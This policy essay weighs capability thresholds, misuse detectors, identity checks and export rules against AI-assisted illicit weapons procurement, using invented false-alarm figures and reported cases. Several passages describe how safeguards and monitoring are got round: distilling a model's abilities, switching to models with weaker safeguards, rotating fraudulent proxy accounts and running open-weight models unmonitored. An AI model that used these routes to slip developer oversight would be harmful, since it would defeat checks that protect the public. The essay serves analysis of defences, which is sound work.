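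This works for hackers because they learn quickly whether a security product has recognised a file. A buyer may wait weeks for a supplier's answer. The supplier may refuse without giving a reason, or may already have reported him. Each attempt also leaves a letter in somebody's files. An agent could draft new versions quickly but would be slow to learn which ones worked.

Timing is another reason to want a threshold. Monitoring begins after release, so for an open-weight developer a test before release is the last chance to hold anything back.

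The point about missing parts is weaker than it looks, because a weapons program that can't get a specialised part usually lacks a willing seller, and a model can't supply one. Common electronics have plenty of sellers, but procurement networks already get these parts in quantity.

The argument about agents is harder to answer, but it concerns autonomy more than procurement. An agent that could manage companies, correspondence and payments for months could also run a fraud or an honest wholesale business. A developer could measure that ability with a general test of long, unsupervised office work that includes a purchasing task. Procurement would then be one stage in a wider assessment of state weapons programs, much as acquisition is one stage in the existing biology tests. This is the most defensible form of threshold, since a model that helped moderately at every stage could matter more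 than its procurement score alone would indicate.

### The case against a threshold

No one has made the opposing argument in print either, though Anthropic supplied its main premise when it called the Moscow buyer's requests "individually mundane". Finding suppliers, comparing quotes and writing polite letters in Chinese are ordinary business skills. If a developer set a capability threshold based on them, every model good enough for office work would cross it.

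The consequences of crossing a procurement threshold would depend on the response it required. Fortune (2025) reports that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". A procurement category under that rule could have stopped the company from releasing any capable model. Developers now more often respond by adding safeguards, but the usual ones are poorly suited to procurement.

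A classifier that blocked requests for quotes would obstruct importers worldwide. A classifier that blocked only openly illegal requests would be useful, but a developer could justify it without a capability threshold. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does little good when a buyer can download another model that writes equally good letters. A developer can also limit a model to approved customers. The National Law Review reports that Claude Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions after the government lifted most of its restrictions in July 2026. That approach can work for a model with advanced hacking skills, but no company could approve in advance everyone who might want help with an invoice.

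Safeguards on one model can also send users to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 by training on its answers, but gave up when the model's safeguards made the attempt less effective. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Someone who only wants help with trade correspondence has far more alternatives than Zhipu had.

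The claim that every model would cross the threshold assumes a low threshold. A developer could instead set it at the point where experienced buyers who use the model get twice as many orders past alert suppliers and screeners as those who don't. Perhaps no current model would reach that threshold, but nobody has run the test. Crossing it could trigger identity checks and closer monitoring, rather than refusals, for accounts whose agents place industrial orders without supervision.

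Under that design, a developer would use the threshold to decide when to spend more on monitoring. The developer would still have to decide which accounts to watch, and it could introduce the same checks without waiting for a test result.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose an AI company has 10 million users who do trade work, and 100 of them are buying illicitly. Its detector flags 95 percent of the illicit users and 0.1 percent of the lawful ones. These numbers are invented, and a real detector would probably do worse. This one would flag 95 illicit users and about 10,000 lawful ones, so banning everyone flagged would cut off about 105 lawful users for each illicit one.

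Staff could review 10,000 falsely flagged accounts. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. For comparison, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using automated safeguards and its own investigators, but it doesn't say how many other accounts were examined.

Reading an account's conversations may not show whether it is being used for illicit procurement. Anthropic had a similar problem with a different kind of case, a network of dating apps on which Claude played invented people. The operators' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A purchasing account may look just as ordinary, however much of it an investigator reads, because what matters is who receives the goods, and the conversations may not show that.

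Account history helps detect illicit buyers because they need many sessions. Suppose a company has 10 million lawful users and 100 illicit ones, each with 50 sessions a year. A session raises a flag 10 percent of the time if the user is illicit and 0.1 percent of the time if not. If the company acted on a single flag, it would act against nearly half a million lawful users a year. If it waited for three, it would act against about 190 and still catch 89 of the illicit users.

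| Rule, with invented numbers | Illicit users flagged | Lawful users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of each account | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Any flag in 50 sessions | More than 99 | About 490,000 | 0.02% |
| At least three flags in 50 sessions | 89 | About 190 | 32% |
| One check of 1,000 accounts named in a tip, 20 of them illicit | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The figures for repeated flags are too optimistic because they assume that false alarms are spread randomly among lawful users. An honest dealer in laboratory equipment who sells to customers near a sanctioned country may set off the detector every week. If one lawful user in a thousand is like this, waiting for three flags still leaves about 10,000 false alarms.

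Account history is also of little use if several people share an account or one organisation uses hundreds. Anthropic describes Chinese proxy services, called "transfer stations", that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards and then sell access. Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to link proxy accounts to the organisation behind them, which can restore some of the lost history.

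Anthropic can also require users to prove their identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, and it would make it harder for someone in Moscow to get access through a VPN. But a middleman in a permitted country can show a genuine passport, and the check doesn't establish who will receive the goods, which is what an export licensing office wants to know.

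Outside tips help more because they raise the share of illicit users among the accounts the detector screens. Suppose a customs service names 1,000 accounts, of which 20 are illicit. The same detector would then flag 19 illicit users and about one lawful user. It is no more accurate than before, but it screens far fewer lawful users. The tip must be accurate, and someone must match a company in a customs file to an account that may be under another name.

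Developers already use outside information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff. It also describes giving findings to governments when relevant, but the company decides whether to share them.

### Banks, cloud companies and reports to governments

Licensing offices, banks and customs services can act on a procurement network without knowing whether it uses AI. But their checks miss a lot, and Arnold expects AI to make them miss more.

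Arnold's best-known worry is agents that run whole schemes. To address it, he proposes identity checks for cloud customers, which he calls "compute-KYC" after the banks' "know your customer" rule. Cloud companies would have to verify anyone renting enough computing power to run networks of agents, and governments would extend export controls and sanctions enforcement to these companies. His reason is that AI-enabled evasion needs a lot of computing power.

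Laundering money through thousands of accounts in real time may take a lot of computing power, but procurement correspondence takes very little. A single machine producing 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second could write more than four million a day, enough for thousands of letters. A rule for large cloud customers would miss a purchasing office that uses so little, and a rule strict enough to include it would cover a vast number of ordinary businesses. Identity checks on cloud customers therefore look more useful against automated laundering than against illicit procurement.

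Arnold also wants the technology industry to set "know-your-API" standards for the connections, called APIs, through which one program uses another. An agent that wanted access to a bank's systems would have to carry an identity token tied to a verified person. This would partly address his fear that a scheme could continue after its operator's arrest, because a bank could block every agent registered to the arrested person. The token would be weaker evidence of who runs an agent if the registered person was a stand-in, and North Korean bankers already seem to control debit cards in the names of hundreds of other people.

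His other proposals concern banks and payment systems:

- Banks that pooled records in the proposed "data enclave" to train detection software would be free of liability under ordinary privacy law.
- Certified testers would regularly attack the screening systems of larger financial institutions with AI.
- Payment systems would freeze automated chains of transfers that moved suspiciously fast, such as through ten countries in ten seconds, until a person had looked at them.
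- Regulators would consider a "safe harbour" for banks that use detection models whose reasoning they can't explain.

The stress tests are probably the most valuable of these for procurement, because they would include an adaptive opponent, which the payment-screening experiments lacked. Attacking the same bank with and without AI would also produce some of the missing evidence about uplift. Arnold would limit compulsory tests to institutions above a certain size. That keeps the cost down, but he also warns that evaders will look for the weakest bank, which may well be small.

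Arnold argues for pooling data because evaders can train their models on leaked records and criminal forums, while privacy law confines banks to their own data. He gives no example of a weapons program that has trained a model this way, though the limits on banks are real. The freeze on fast transfers would matter little to a buyer who is paying one invoice and doesn't need speed. A safe harbour might help banks find unfamiliar schemes, but investigators would find it hard to confirm or dismiss an alarm that nobody can explain.

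None of this would require an AI developer to report a suspicious buyer, though developers have some procedures for alerting outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), introduced in May to show how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code, includes external reporting among the steps for handling critical safety incidents. A customer asking for quotes on magnetometers would probably not count as such an incident.

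A broader duty could resemble banks' duty to report suspicious transactions. Suppose the company in the invented example sent all its flagged accounts to a licensing office. If the office already had doubts about a third of the 95 illicit users and one in a thousand of the lawful ones, comparing its own list with the company's would leave about 32 illicit users and ten lawful ones. The office could sort the flags better than the company because it has information the company lacks.

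The drawback would be that the company had given a government the details of 10,000 honest traders, many foreign and some competitors of that government's own firms. Authorities could instead send AI companies the names of suspected buyers, as they already do with sanctions lists. That would expose fewer innocent people, but an intelligence service may not want hundreds of company employees to learn whom it suspects. No published proposal seems to work out either arrangement for AI firms. Arnold suggests that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team set up a group to investigate North Korea's use of AI, and that group could receive reports about that country.

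### Customers who arrive through subsidiaries

A developer may verify a company's name and address and still not know whom it serves. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. According to the Atlantic Council, this was legal because current export law does not restrict such subsidiaries' access to AI. There is no sign in the account that the subsidiaries bought the services for weapons programs, but a procurement network could also buy them through a foreign subsidiary.

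The companies set different limits on access. Google permits its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned customers where it thinks it can enforce its protections, but not in mainland China or Hong Kong. It has suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation carried out through Singapore subsidiaries.

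American export restrictions may soon apply to some of these structures. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule two months later as part of a trade truce with China. Days before the suspension was due to end in November 2026, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), which links the extension to China's agreement to suspend its own limits on rare earth exports.

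The ownership test adds listed owners' stakes together and repeats the calculation at each level of ownership. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, gives an example in which two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of a third. Their stakes total 50 percent, so the rule covers the third company. If that company owns half of a fourth, the rule covers the fourth too, even though the listed companies' combined indirect share of it is only a quarter.

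The rule would work better against a conglomerate with declared subsidiaries than against a weapons program's front company. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* stresses that the rule depends on ownership rather than control, so it would not automatically cover a company that a listed party runs but owns less than half of. A front company may legally belong to a private middleman and have no listed owner. Using one to buy for a listed customer is likely to break the law even while the rule is suspended, according to BIS guidance that Kharon quotes, but an exporter first has to find out who the customer is. The rule would affect access to AI models only if the Commerce Department treated that access as an export, as it did in June 2026.

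The Atlantic Council wants resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners at every level of the chain. It also wants export officials to track people as well as companies, because in the spyware trade the same founders keep reappearing at new firms. Tracking people would address the weakness of lists, and it resembles how investigators found North Korean fronts by looking for shared directors. Resellers would be hard to check. Anthropic says MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built a proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. A developer that asked such a reseller who its customers were would have to rely on the answer.

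### Models that no developer can watch

Open-weight models limit the effectiveness of both thresholds and monitoring. In May 2026, according to The National Law Review, the US government's AI evaluators judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July they rated GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, as comparable overall to a leading American model released about six months earlier. A purchasing office that can manage with a model several months behind the frontier can therefore download one and keep its letters on its own computers, where AI providers can't monitor them.

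Banning an account does little once the user has moved to other models. Anthropic banned an account that was used to build a phone-surveillance system with Claude for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban interrupted the design work, but the system kept running because it used locally installed models. Anthropic also warns that when a rival trains a model on Claude's answers, the model gains abilities from Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that warning, but it is right that nothing requires the copy to refuse the requests Claude refused.

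Many people use open-weight models through websites and routing services instead of running them privately. The National Law Review puts Chinese models' share of the text processed on one large routing platform at about 61 percent. The company running such a service could monitor for misuse as Anthropic does, if it chose to or a government required it. A company in a country that tolerates illicit procurement may neither choose to monitor nor be required to.

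A user who avoids American developers may still have his requests sent to one. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One of the customers was an IT operator handling data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and the forwarded requests exposed live passwords to a government database. A buyer who chose DeepSeek's service for secrecy could also have had his requests forwarded to Anthropic, though he could avoid this by running the model himself.

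Monitoring is therefore likely to catch buyers who are careless, hurried or want the best model. If only American developers adopted a threshold, it would affect much the same people. A careful buyer who runs his own model would escape both, but he would still have to deal with a manufacturer, a bank and customs.
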